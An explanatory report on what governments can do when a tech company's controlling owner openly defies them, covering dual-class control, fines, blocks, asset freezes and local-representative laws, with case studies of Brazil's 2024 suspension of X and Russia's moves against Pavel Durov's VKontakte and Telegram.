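# What states can do when a tech company's controlling owner openly defies them

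## Why one person's control changes what a state can do

Governments order technology companies every day to take down posts, hand over data or pay fines. Most companies comply, bargain or go to court. A few have refused in public, and some of those are controlled by one person who needed nobody's permission to refuse. Since 2014, Brazil, Russia, France, the European Union and the United States have each confronted companies run by Elon Musk, who controls the rocket maker SpaceX and the social network X, or by Pavel Durov, who founded the messaging service Telegram. China has moved against companies built by its own entrepreneurs. The United States has also had a dispute with Anthropic, an AI developer whose chief executive does not control it, which makes the case a useful contrast.

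A controlling owner is a person who can decide alone what a company does, through majority ownership, extra voting rights or a legal structure with the same effect. Open defiance is a public refusal to obey an order that the state treats as binding. A lever is any measure a state can take to change a company's conduct, such as a fine, a block, a seizure or an arrest.

### How one person comes to control a company

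Shareholders elect a company's directors, and the directors hire and fire the chief executive. Anyone who casts more than half of the votes therefore chooses the directors who might otherwise overrule him. The simplest way to control that many votes is to own more than half of the company. Someone who owns all of it has no other shareholders to answer to.

Founders who need outside money have to sell shares, and many keep control through dual-class shares, where one class carries several votes per share. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 13 that carry ten votes each, and the public holds 87 that carry one each. The founder casts 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. If nobody else holds ten-vote shares, a founder who holds a fraction *s* of the company, all of it in those shares, has 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. That is a majority once *s* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%.

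Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, comes close to the worked example. Shareholders campaigning for equal votes there put Mark Zuckerberg's holding at 14% of the economic interest and more than 61% of the votes, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in the investor network PRI's database of resolutions. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that about 10% of US companies going public in 2000 were dual-class, meaning their shares carried unequal votes, compared with about 35% in 2025. This has been the usual structure among technology companies since 2020, and in 2025 dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the market value of new technology listings. SpaceX went public with this structure in June 2026, and Musk owns about 42% of the claim on its profits and controls more than 80% of the votes.

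A company's charter, its founding legal document, can give shareholders rights beyond their votes. SpaceX told investors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its share sale, that holders of the ten-vote Class B shares would elect 51% of the board for as long as one such share existed. Only those holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he holds most of the Class B shares. Pension fund officials objected in a letter, described by Fortune (2026), that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose the job only by voting against himself.

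Such control can last after the owner sells most of their shares, and even after they die. The law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) pointed out in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* that Musk could sell any fraction of his equity without weakening his control, though under the prospectus he must keep a majority of the Class B shares. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, they found that a substantial majority of dual-class companies let the controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity. If Musk died, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages the trusts that hold his shares, and the prospectus does not name these people.

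Some forms of control are harder to spot from a list of share classes. At Bumble, the dating-app company, a share carries ten votes if a "principal stockholder" holds it and one vote otherwise, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Misalignment Under the Radar*. Delaware also lets boards give a shareholder core powers by contract. Its 2025 statute recognises a "controlling stockholder" only above formal thresholds, such as a third of the votes. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) objected that this leaves out many founders whose influence far exceeds their votes. A government that wants its order obeyed probably cares less about the legal label than about whether anyone inside the company can overrule the owner.

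### What changes when one person decides

In a widely held company, where many investors hold shares and none has a majority, a state can count on other people to apply pressure. A fine or a ban cuts profits, the share price falls, and investors complain. Directors who fear for their seats then change the policy or replace the chief executive, even if neither they nor the investors agree with the state.

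When one owner controls a company, the other investors can do little more than complain. The Meta campaigners listed more than $2 billion in regulatory fines and an October 2025 fall in the share price that erased $214 billion of market value. They also wrote that 88% of outside shareholders backed equal votes in 2025, but the voting structure did not change. The 88% is the campaigners' own figure, and ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, was still asking Meta to publish its vote tallies by share class. Meta may well have changed some products in response to the fines, but its outside shareholders could not make it do so.

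A controller with a small stake also bears less of any loss. If a state fines the company in the worked example $100 million, the founder, who owns 13 shares, bears $13 million and the public bears the rest. Similarly, when a controller stays in charge too long, public investors bear most of the cost while the controller keeps the benefits of control, according to an article in ProMarket. The article's example is Sumner Redstone, who controlled the media company Viacom through dual-class shares into his nineties, when he reportedly could not speak or write clearly.

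Someone who owns the whole company, by contrast, bears the full cost of a fine. But he can decide that a principle or a grudge is worth the money, and no shareholder can sue him or vote him out for it. So a fine large enough to make a board comply may not make a controlling owner comply, whether or not he owns the whole company.

The same freedom helps the state when the owner changes his mind, because he has no board to win over and can reverse a policy within hours. The state therefore has to work out what one person cares about, which could be his liberty or another company that he values more than the one in dispute.

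Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in the job longer. Over the first ten years after listing, they spend an expected 6.24 years in it, against 6.53 at companies with one class of share. Founders stay about 1.1 years longer than other chief executives, whatever the share structure. These are averages over thousands of listings, though, and presumably few of those chief executives ever received a government order that they wanted to defy. Some of them were not the controlling owner either. The averages are a good reason to doubt that dual-class shares make every chief executive immovable, but they don't show what happens when a state confronts a controlling owner who is determined to defy it.

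### Six groups of levers

The measures available to a state fall into six groups.

| Group | What the state does | Why the company might change course |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fines the company or freezes its accounts | Defiance starts to cost more than obedience |
| Market access | Has internet providers block the service, or app stores drop it | The company loses its users and income in that country |
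| People | Questions, charges or detains staff, a representative or the owner | Someone within reach bears the risk in person |
| Affiliates | Fines the owner's other companies or takes their assets | The owner stands to lose something outside the dispute |
| Ownership | Forces a sale, strips votes or takes a special shareholding | A different person makes the decision |
| Inputs | Withholds contracts, licences, permits or chips | The company cannot operate or grow as planned |

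Fines are the obvious first step, but a company with no presence in the country can refuse to pay them. At one count, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had issued 16 fines under the Online Safety Act to six companies, totalling nearly £4 million, though some were not yet due. When it fined the message board 4chan £500,000, the board's lawyer replied with jokes about a hamster, and City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'* reported that much of the money from Ofcom's fines remained unpaid. Ofcom can pursue the debt through the courts, but it cannot have a site blocked for an unpaid fine alone (Ofcom, 2026). It must first show a court that the site is still breaking its safety duties, and any block covers only the United Kingdom.

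Restricting a platform's market access appeals to states largely because it works through other companies. Internet providers, banks and app stores usually have local offices and no stake in the dispute. A British court can order payment providers and advertisers to drop a platform. In Malaysia, a commentator quoted by Malay Mail (2026) suggested that the central bank could stop a non-compliant platform from collecting subscription fees. US lawmakers pressed Apple and Alphabet, Google's owner, to remove X and its chatbot Grok from their app stores, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). But a block affects every user in the country, including those who had no part in the dispute.

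The corporate veil, the rule that a company's debts and offences are its own and not its shareholders', limits a state's ability to put pressure on a company's affiliates. A state can overcome this limit by treating several companies under one controller as a single economic unit. Investors now have to price in that risk. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) noted that SpaceX had warned of more actions like the "Brazil Asset Seizure", in which Brazil froze the funds of SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, over a dispute with X, which SpaceX did not own at the time.

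Measures that target ownership are the most drastic, since they remove the owner instead of persuading him. The split between votes and profits may let a state demand that an owner surrender his votes but keep his claim on the profits. In some of the economic models that Adams and Ferreira review, an incumbent who can hand over control on those terms has no reason to block a better successor. The simplest of those models assume that he cares only about the value of the company. An owner willing to defy a government probably wants control for its own sake, so he would likely fight to keep his votes even if he could keep the profits.

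A state's control over what a company needs matters most where the state is itself a large customer or supplier. The US government provides roughly a fifth of SpaceX's revenue, Washington Technology reported. It could in principle buy less, but it is unclear how much of what SpaceX provides it could do without.

### Where a state can enforce its orders

International law treats making a rule and enforcing it differently. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020), an encyclopedia entry, traces the difference to the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, about whether a Turkish court could try a French national over a collision on the high seas. A state may apply its laws to conduct abroad if it has a sufficient connection to that conduct. For technology companies, the usual basis is the "effects principle", which covers foreign conduct with substantial effects on the state's own territory. European authorities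 have relied on it in antitrust cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, although states disagree on how far it goes.

A state's power to enforce its orders is much narrower. Unless a rule of international law permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory. A Brazilian judge can order an American company to close a user's account, but cannot send officers to its American headquarters or seize the money in its American bank account.

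In February 2025, Trump Media and the video platform Rumble asked a federal court in Florida to block the enforcement of orders from Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court. According to Digital Policy Alert, the court refused because neither government had tried to enforce the orders, so there was nothing yet to rule on. The companies were still pursuing the case in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump Media battles Brazilian government in novel censorship case* (2026).

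What a state can do depends on whether it is the company's home state or a host state. The home state, where the company is incorporated and has its main assets and staff, can reach nearly everything, including offices, bank accounts, permits, and usually the owner. A host state, meaning any other state where the company has users or does business, can reach only what lies inside its borders. That may include local staff, payments from local customers, property of the owner's other companies, and the owner himself if he visits.

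A home state can also shield its companies. In 1982 and 1996, the United States tried to penalise foreign firms for dealing with the Soviet Union and Cuba. Other governments protested and passed "blocking statutes" against the measures. Kamminga noted that the United States eventually suspended enforcement.

Many host states have responded by demanding a local representative, a person or office within their reach that receives orders and answers for them. Russia has required one since January 2022 from foreign sites with more than 500,000 daily Russian users, according to Global Voices' *What does Russia's new “hostage-taking” law mean for social media companies?* (2022). Turkey requires the representative to be a Turkish citizen or a company under Turkish law. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires one from online intermediaries that serve the EU without an establishment there,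 according to *Designation of legal representatives*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Act's text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, allows the authorities to hold the representative itself liable.

Laws requiring internet firms to have local staff look alike on paper, but critics worry about how governments will treat those staff. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression online, calls them "hostage-taking laws" because a state could detain staff when their employer refuses an order, according to Techdirt's *Governments Around The World Want To Require Local Employees Of Internet Firms*. EFF, an American digital-rights group, warned that a representative in Turkey could face arrest and criminal charges, and retaliation for refusing a disproportionate order.

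### How to judge whether a lever worked

Four questions allow a comparison between confrontations as different as a blocked app and a cancelled contract:

1. Did the company do what the state ordered? A company may pay the fine and ignore the rest, or settle on terms the state never asked for.
2. How fast did it act? Two weeks and two years call for different explanations, and over two years plenty of other things could have changed the owner's mind.
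3. Did the change last? A controlling owner who can give way in a day can also go back on it in a day.
4. What did it cost the state and the users? A state can win while its citizens lose a service they depend on, or scare off other companies.

These questions apply to open defiance, not lawful appeals. A company that appeals accepts that a court will have the last word, and a court may suspend the order in the meantime. A company that delays, or complies a little less than it claims to, can frustrate a regulator just as much as one that openly defies it, but it does not publicly challenge the state's authority, so the state has less reason to escalate.

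The four questions don't determine whether the order was lawful or decent. SpaceX warned its investors about future seizures "whether or not consistent with local and international law". A company has an obvious interest in suggesting that a state's actions against it may be unlawful, but sometimes it is right. A government that threatens to jail a local employee until her company hands over a dissident's messages could get a quick, complete and lasting result with little harm to itself, even though the company would have been right to refuse.

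## X in Brazil, 2024

In August 2024, Alexandre de Moraes threatened to jail X's representative in Brazil unless the company blocked a list of accounts. X closed its Brazilian office instead. Moraes then ordered a block on the whole platform. Within 39 days, X had paid its fines, appointed a new representative and told the court that it had obeyed every order. Brazilian lawyers disagree about how much of this the law allowed.

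### From compliance to refusal

Many of the accounts belonged to supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing president who lost the 2022 election. His followers rioted in Brasília on 8 January 2023, and by August 2024 the Supreme Court had issued more than 220 convictions over what it treated as an attempted coup. Moraes oversaw the court's inquiries into "digital militias", groups he suspected of spreading falsehoods and inciting attacks on democratic institutions. He ordered platforms to block accounts, and for years X complied. Its lawyers told the court in April 2024 that it had suspended or blocked 226 users since 2019, according to ABC News' *Brazil blocks Musk's X after company refuses to name local representative*.

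On 6 April 2024, Musk began a public campaign against the court and announced that X would lift the restrictions, even if that hurt its profits. In response, Moraes added him to the digital-militias inquiry and opened another into obstruction of justice and incitement to crime. The inquiries put little immediate pressure on Musk because he was in the United States, beyond the court's reach.

X Brasil, the local subsidiary, argued more conventionally in a court filing that neither it nor its representative could run the platform or decide whether to obey a blocking order, because only X's foreign companies had that power. On 9 April, Moraes refused to shift responsibility abroad. Moraes (2024) later quoted the filing in his vote to his colleagues as evidence that Musk alone decided whether X obeyed a Brazilian court.

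Critics had objected to the inquiries long before Musk did. *Ecossistema digital e os efeitos epistemologicos da suspensao do X* (2026), a Brazilian case study, argues that the court gave itself investigating powers in breach of the constitution's separation of functions, so that it acted as investigator, victim and judge at once. It could then block accounts without a request from federal prosecutors. The court justified its role as self-defence against coordinated attacks on the country's institutions. That may explain why it started the inquiries, but not why the judge who led them also had to rule on them. The objection has less force against the suspension of X itself, because the prosecutor-general, Paulo Gonet, supported it in writing and four other justices voted for it.

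Gonet also questioned how principled Musk's refusal was. He cited a Brazilian press report that Musk had obeyed hundreds of removal orders from the governments of India and Turkey without complaint.

### The August orders and the closed office

On 7 August, Moraes gave X two hours to block the accounts of nine people, including Senator Marcos do Val and a teenager, or be fined R$50,000 (about US$8,900) a day. The case concerned an alleged attempt to obstruct police work. Police had told the Supreme Federal Court (STF) that two profiles had announced a project by the blogger Allan dos Santos to expose federal officers working on the court's cases. Moraes wrote that Google and Meta obeyed equivalent orders on time. X received its order by email on 12 August and did nothing.

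X could argue that the orders were void under Article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law, which requires a court order to clearly identify the unlawful content. Moraes had ordered X to block whole accounts, which also blocks future posts. He answered that the constitution allows such measures against people who use free expression for criminal purposes. X had little chance to test this on appeal. On 16 August, the First Panel, one of the court's two groups of five justices, unanimously refused to hear X Brasil's appeal in a parallel case, holding that the company had no legal interest of its own in defending its users' accounts.

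Moraes had meanwhile sent a court officer to find X's legal representative. The officer learned that the man no longer held the post, and his successor did not reply to an email. On the evening of 16 August, Moraes had the order served on the company's lawyer instead. If X did not comply within 24 hours, its Brazilian administrator would face a personal fine of R$20,000 a day, removal from the company's management, and arrest.

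The next day, X published the confidential order and announced that it was closing its Brazilian office to protect its staff, who it said had no control over what the platform blocked. The service stayed available to Brazilians. X also complained that the public knew nothing about such orders. Secrecy can keep a suspect from destroying evidence, but blocking an account alerts the account holder. After that, secrecy mainly kept outsiders from judging whether the orders were justified. Moraes did make his later suspension order public.

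Justice Alexandre de Moraes treated the closure of X's Brazilian office as an attempt to escape Brazilian law, which requires a foreign company operating in the country to keep a representative with power to settle any matter and receive court papers. But if X Brasil described its powers accurately, its administrator could not have blocked the accounts herself. In that case, the threat to arrest her could work only if Musk cared enough about her to give way. Musk instead removed her from the post, and the court lost the one person within its reach who could answer for X.

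### Making Starlink pay

X's frozen Brazilian funds did not cover its fines, so on 24 August Moraes declared that X Brasil and Starlink's two Brazilian companies formed a de facto economic group (*grupo econômico de fato*) under Musk and SpaceX. He held each company liable for all the fines. Under his definition, legally separate companies form such a group if they share one command and pursue convergent aims, even without a formal agreement.

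*Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil* (Carvalho, 2024) reports that Justice Alexandre de Moraes froze Starlink's bank accounts, cars, real estate, boats and aircraft, and told the central bank to stop the company from sending money abroad or receiving it. Starlink announced the freeze on 29 August. It could no longer take payments from customers, and Musk promised to serve them for free until the matter was settled.

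Brazilian law already makes companies in a group liable for each other's debts in some areas. The labour code does so for wages, and Moraes cited rulings on civil and tax debts by the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters. Article 50 of the Civil Code also lets a judge disregard a company's separate legal existence when someone abuses it. Moraes argued that Musk had done this by shutting X Brasil with the declared aim of continuing to disobey.

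Moraes's reasoning was weak where it extended liability from X to Starlink. Since 2019, the existence of an economic group has not been enough under article 50, and there must also be abuse. The abuse Moraes described was X's. Most of his evidence linked Starlink to SpaceX, which nobody disputed, and the main link between Starlink and X was Musk. Luca Belli of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a university in Rio de Janeiro, called the extension "highly questionable" because the two businesses were not integrated, though he thought the suspension of X itself was appropriate.

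Moraes's figures were also unreliable. He put Musk's holding in X's parent company at 9.2%, which looks like the stake Musk held in Twitter before he bought the company in 2022. For SpaceX he relied on a 2018 filing with the US telecoms regulator that listed Musk as holding 50.5% of the shares and 78.7% of the votes. The errors don't weaken the claim that Musk ran both companies. But if the SpaceX figure is roughly right, other investors owned nearly half of SpaceX, whose subsidiary paid X's fines, and they had no say in X's conduct.

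Starlink complained that the order was secret and that it had no chance to defend itself. It asked the court to lift the freeze, but another justice, Cristiano Zanin, left it in place. The company appealed again, as Correio Braziliense's *STF mantém bloqueio do X; Starlink recorre* (2024) reported. The panel that soon upheld the suspension of X did not vote on the freeze, because Moraes asked his colleagues to confirm only the suspension and the penalty for evading it.

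### The suspension

On 28 August, the court replied to one of X's own posts with a summons giving Musk and his companies 24 hours to name a representative or lose access to the country. When the Brazilian bar association later challenged the penalty for evading the ban, it noted that no such summons had been issued on X before, according to STF's *ADPF 1190* (2024). Musk posted a picture of a judge behind bars and promised Moraes that it would come true. At 8:08 pm on 29 August, the court's clerks recorded that nobody had replied.

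Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil the next day. The ban would last until X had obeyed all his orders in the case, paid its fines and named a representative. He gave Anatel, the telecoms regulator, 24 hours to carry it out. Anatel told internet providers to block X, and the large operators began at midnight. A block like this depends on every provider cooperating, users not finding a way round it, and the service staying at the addresses the providers have blocked.

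#### Penalties for ordinary users

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a user's traffic through another server, often abroad, so that the local provider cannot see which site they are visiting. Moraes set a fine of R$50,000 a day for any person or company that used one to reach X. Three weeks earlier, he had threatened X with the same daily fine for disobeying him. His first version of the order also gave Apple and Google five days to remove X and several VPN apps from their stores. He suspended that part the same day to avoid possibly unnecessary disruption to other companies.

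*OAB pedirá ao STF revisão de multa para usuário que acessar X* (Laboissière, 2024) reports the bar association's objection that no one should be fined without a hearing and a chance to defend themselves. A political party, Novo, asked the court to lift the suspension or at least the VPN fine. Filipe Medon, who teaches digital law at the Getulio Vargas Foundation, defended the fine as an unusual way to make the ban work. He has a point, since many Brazilians were asking about VPNs on X before the ban began. But it was unclear how the authorities would detect VPN use, and a fine that could ruin most households is hard to justify for reading a website, whatever its owner has done.

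#### The panel's vote

All five justices of the First Panel upheld the suspension on 2 September. Luiz Fux had a reservation about the VPN fine, according to JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Federal Court upholds nationwide suspension of X* (2024). He wanted penalties to apply only to people who used the platform to break the law, not to everyone outside the case who accessed it. Flávio Dino responded to broader objections by distinguishing appeals, which the courts permit, from obstruction of their orders.

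Zanin found the legal basis in the Marco Civil, Brasil de Fato reported. Article 12 of that law lists warnings, fines, temporary suspension and a ban on activities as penalties for breaching the articles on users' records and personal data, but X's offence was refusing to block accounts. The 2026 case study reports that many jurists thought the court had stretched the article beyond its limits. But the digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil, in its *Nota pública sobre a decisão do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2024), called the suspension proportionate because X had repeatedly disobeyed the country's highest court.

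Brazil's lower courts had already shut down WhatsApp several times in 2015 and 2016 for withholding user data. In 2022, Moraes threatened to block Telegram nationwide, and the company appointed a representative and stayed online. This is the closest precedent for the X case, and Moraes probably expected Musk to give way under the same threat.

#### Starlink as an internet provider

Starlink, as an internet provider, was also required to block X. It told Anatel informally that it would refuse, which the regulator's president, Carlos Baigorri, made public on 1 September. Two days later it agreed to comply, although its assets were still frozen. Starlink had only about 225,000 broadband contracts in Brazil, or 0.5% of the market, so its refusal would hardly have weakened the ban. But it needed Anatel's permission to operate in Brazil, and the risk of losing that licence, which ran until March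 2027, may explain why Musk gave way on Starlink weeks before he gave way on X.

### How X gave way

Freezing the companies' accounts let Moraes collect the fines without Musk's consent. On 11 September, he ordered the transfer of R$18.35 million to the national treasury. About R$7.28 million came from X and R$11.07 million from Starlink, according to Congresso em Foco. The two banks confirmed the transfers the next day, and Moraes unfroze the companies' assets. X stayed blocked because it had not met his other conditions.

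The following week, X worked again for many Brazilians. Anatel reported that an app update had restored access, and outside experts saw that X was now routing users through Cloudflare, whose servers deliver content for many websites. JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order* reports that on 19 September, Moraes set a fine of R$5 million a day and told Anatel to block the servers involved, including those of Cloudflare and two similar companies. X said its return was an accidental result of changing its network provider, but Moraes called it deliberate. The move temporarily defeated a block aimed at X's old addresses, though X soon went offline again. A state that blocks a shared delivery network also risks cutting off unrelated sites.

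Fortune's *Elon Musk's X takes first step to comply with judge* (2024) reported that by 21 September, three weeks into the ban, X had named a representative, but Moraes wanted more documents. On 26 September, X told the court that it had carried out all his decisions. Four weeks after calling his orders illegal, the company also announced that it respected the sovereignty of the countries where it operated.

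On 27 September, Moraes then demanded R$10 million for the September return, equal to two days at the rate he had set. He accepted the new representative but fined her R$300,000 over his August decisions, equal to 15 days at R$20,000. He also required Starlink to drop its appeals before X could return, according to ABC News' *Brazil judge makes new requests to allow X to be reinstated*. This last condition, which made one company's return depend on another giving up its appeals, is hard to reconcile with the panel's reasoning. Dino had said that the courts allow appeals and punish only obstruction.

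X paid R$28.6 million (about US$5.2 million) on 4 October but sent it to the wrong government account, and the court kept the ban in place until the money was transferred, according to JURIST's *Brazil supreme court rules fine must reach correct account* (2024). Moraes lifted the ban on 8 October, and access returned over the next day or so. The R$18.35 million in daily fines, the R$10 million and the R$300,000 add up to R$28.65 million, so X seems to have deposited the full sum even though the treasury had already received the R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts. It is unclear whether Starlink got its R$11.07 million back.

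| Order | X's first response | What X did in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Block nine people's accounts (7 August) | Ignored it | Told the court on 26 September that it had complied |
| Pay the daily fines (from mid-August) | Did not pay | Deposited R$28.6 million in October, after the court had already taken R$18.35 million from frozen accounts |
| Name a representative (28 August) | Let the 24-hour deadline pass | Named one by 21 September |
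| Stay offline during the ban (30 August) | Came back briefly in September | Went offline again and paid a R$10 million fine |

Losing its Brazilian users probably did most to change X's conduct. Two weeks of fines had no effect, and the threat of arrest led X to leave. Musk let the 29 August deadline pass even though he already knew about the freeze on Starlink. Brazil was one of X's largest markets outside the United States, with more than 20 million users, some of whom were already directing their followers to the rival network Bluesky. Carvalho wrote in the first week of the ban that Musk seemed willing to accept it because it raised his profile as a defender of free speech. If so, he had changed his mind within three weeks. The freeze may still have helped by showing Musk that Brazil could keep holding a company he valued more liable for X's fines. Because the ban and the freeze overlapped,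 their effects cannot be separated with much confidence.

Blocking X also caused considerable problems for Brazil. Users lost a major network, and candidates lost a way to reach voters, during the campaign for local elections in more than 5,000 municipalities. X returned two days after the first round of voting. Anatel, the court and the federal police all reported cyberattacks. The Senate's economic affairs committee discussed the economic effects of the ban and the Starlink freeze at a hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). Congress's advisory body on communications, the Conselho de Comunicação Social, supported the court and accused X of trying to put itself beyond the law.

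### American retaliation and the 2026 elections

The United States, X's home state, did not rescue the company during the ban, but it later punished Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who ordered it. In July 2025, the Trump administration revoked Moraes's US visa and announced a 40% surcharge on many Brazilian exports. On 30 July, it imposed financial sanctions on him for alleged human rights abuses, specifically arbitrary pretrial detention and violating freedom of expression, according to the Federal Register. The sanctions block any property he has within US jurisdiction. Clifford Chance's *OFAC Designates Brazilian Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes* (2025) explained that Brazilian banks also had to keep every American element out of their dealings with him. The Treasury sanctioned his wife in September.

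The quarrel was mainly about Bolsonaro, whose trial Moraes led, although the complaint about free expression echoed Musk's. The court still convicted Bolsonaro in September 2025. In November, Washington exempted key Brazilian exports from the surcharge, according to Particle, a news aggregator. On 12 December, it lifted the sanctions on Moraes, his wife and a family-linked institute (Laboissière, 2025). Bloomberg's *US Lifts Sanctions on Brazil Judge Who Led Bolsonaro Trial* (2025) described this as part of repairing relations after both Moraes and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had refused to back down. It is unclear whether Moraes got his visa back. X had obeyed the court months before Washington imposed any of these measures, so they can't have helped it in 2024, but another country considering Brazil's approach would have to count them among the risks.

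In June 2025, the Supreme Court held article 19 of the Marco Civil partly unconstitutional. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of illegal post if they leave them up after a complaint, even without a court order. They must also keep a representative in Brazil, so closing their office there is itself a breach.

X dealt more quietly with Brazil's electoral court (TSE) before the October 2026 presidential election. In July, the two signed an agreement to give voters reliable election information, according to the court's *Eleições 2026* (2026). On 19 October, the court told X and Meta to end what it considered privileged treatment of two right-wing figures, the congressman Nikolas Ferreira and the influencer Pablo Marçal, as Maia reported in *TSE* (2026). Three days later, after Lula's coalition complained that the platforms favoured his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, the court gave both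 companies 24 hours to explain how they used AI, ranked political posts, ran election advertisements and removed content. Each company faced a fine of R$500,000 a day if it failed to respond without justification, according to Xinhua's *Brazil's electoral court seeks explanations from Meta, X ahead of runoff* (2026). That is ten times the daily fine X had ignored in August 2024.

Any objection Musk may have had to these orders did not grow into another national confrontation before the runoff on 25 October. In November, the electoral court fined Meta, not X, R$7.5 million for disobeying it during the presidential campaign, according to JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026).

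## Telegram in Russia, 2014 to 2026

Russia has confronted Pavel Durov three times in twelve years. He lost his first company, VKontakte, in 2014. Russia tried to block his second, Telegram, from 2018 to 2020 and failed. Since August 2025 it has blocked the app well enough to drive many users elsewhere, but Telegram has still not publicly accepted Russia's terms. Brazil, by contrast, blocked X for 39 days and got most of what it had ordered.

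### How Durov lost VKontakte

Durov founded VKontakte, a social network similar to Facebook, in 2006. By 2013 it was the largest in Russia, and the opposition used it to organise. The authorities wanted him to remove opposition groups' pages, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Issues Arrest Warrant for Pavel Durov for Aiding Terrorism* (2026). The Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, also wanted information about activists and opposition politicians. Durov refused, and in April 2014 he published some of the orders on his own page.

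Durov ran VKontakte but held only about 12% of its shares. He had a majority of the votes only because Mail.ru Group, the internet company of the billionaire Alisher Usmanov, had let him vote its stake of about 40% since 2012. He would lose control if Usmanov withdrew that right.

Durov then lost his position at VKontakte over about a year. In April 2013, two other early shareholders sold their combined 48% to United Capital Partners, a Moscow investment fund whose head had sat on the boards of state companies. The same month, investigators searched VKontakte's offices over a road accident that they blamed on Durov. In January 2014 he sold his own shares to Ivan Tavrin, who ran a mobile operator that Usmanov controlled, and Tavrin soon passed them to Mail.ru. That April, VKontakte dismissed Durov as chief executive by holding him to a resignation letter that he said he had withdrawn, and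 he left Russia.

Kolomychenko (2026), in *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?*, described the sale of Durov's VKontakte stake as forced and attributed it to his stand-off with the FSB. Some of the pressure may have been commercial. United Capital Partners accused Durov of using VKontakte's resources to build Telegram, which he launched in 2013, and any investor might want to remove a chief executive for that.

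The state gained lasting control of VKontakte without having to seize or block it. A subsidiary of Gazprom, the state gas company, now controls VKontakte's owner, VK. Kolomychenko wrote that VKontakte has repeatedly given user data to the security services without a court decision, apparently sometimes after only an email from an investigator. But Durov kept Telegram, which he runs from Dubai and owns himself, so Russia had no other shareholders to turn against him.

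### Why the 2018 block failed

Russia's Yarovaya Law requires online services to give the FSB the keys to decrypt messages on request. Telegram said it could not comply. In April 2018 Roskomnadzor, the agency that regulates and censors the Russian internet, ordered Telegram blocked.

The block was essentially a list of server addresses that internet providers had to refuse, as was Brazil's later block of X. Telegram rented space from large international hosting companies and kept moving to new addresses, and the app on each phone connected to the new ones. Roskomnadzor responded by blacklisting millions of addresses at Amazon, the German host Hetzner and others, according to *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026), a guide from the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona. Some unrelated services that shared those addresses stopped working, including internet-connected water boilers.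 Telegram could easily get new addresses, but each one Roskomnadzor blocked risked disrupting more unrelated services.

Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020, citing Durov's stated readiness to fight terrorism on the platform. Telegram soon became Russian officials' preferred messenger, which led to rumours that Durov had reached an arrangement with the FSB.

Russia's blocks on other platforms then made Telegram bigger. When the authorities blocked Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, much of the Russian media moved to Telegram. Its daily reach among people aged 12 and over was 23% before the Instagram block, 33% straight after it and 65% in February 2026, according to figures from the audience measurement company Mediascope reported in Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*.

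### Filtering inside the operators' networks

After failing to block Telegram in 2018, Russia changed its blocking method. Under the "sovereign internet" law of 2019, every provider must install filtering devices that Roskomnadzor alone controls, known as TSPU ("technical means of countering threats"). They use deep packet inspection, which examines the data passing through as well as its address. Encryption hides what a message says, but a messenger's traffic still has a recognisable pattern. Once a device recognises Telegram, it can let the connection through, drop it, or slow it by whatever percentage Roskomnadzor chooses. Telegram gains little by moving to a new address, because the pattern stays the same.

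The rollout of the devices was complete by 2023. Providers cannot switch them off, and Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun to convict and fine providers whose traffic bypassed the devices.

Roskomnadzor used the system on Telegram in stages. In August 2025 it blocked voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, officially to stop phone fraud, and by October it was fully restricting both apps in Russia's southern regions. On 10 February 2026 it announced tighter restrictions on Telegram nationwide, saying that the company broke Russian law and failed to protect personal data. Meduza's *Telegram blocking rate in Russia reaches 95%* tracked the next two months using data from OONI, an international project that collects connection tests from volunteers. Signs of blocking appeared in 72% of tests by 20 March and in 95% by the morning of 10 April.

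In 2025 the devices could handle 382 terabits per second, but by mid-March 2026 industry sources said this was no longer enough. An overloaded system switches into a bypass mode and lets traffic through, which can briefly restore WhatsApp and other blocked services. A proxy built into Telegram reportedly adds to the load by generating large amounts of meaningless traffic. The government plans to raise capacity to 954 terabits per second by 2030, at a cost of about $186 million.

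### Max, the state-backed replacement

In 2018, Russians who lost access to Telegram had no state-approved messenger to move to. In 2025 VK, the company that now owns Durov's first social network, launched one called Max, modelled on China's WeChat. President Vladimir Putin signed a decree on the "national messenger" that June. Durov said the restrictions on Telegram were meant to "force Russians to use a different app".

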